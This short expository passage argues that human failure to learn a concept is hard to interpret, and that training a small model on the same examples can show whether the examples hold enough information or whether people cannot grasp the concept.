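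People's failure to learn a concept is less informative than success, because they may have needed more examples, more time or better teaching. Training a small model on the same examples would help explain the failure. If the model also fails, the examples may not contain enough information to learn the concept. If the model succeeds and people still fail after months of practice with notes and computer tools, humans may be unable to grasp the concept.
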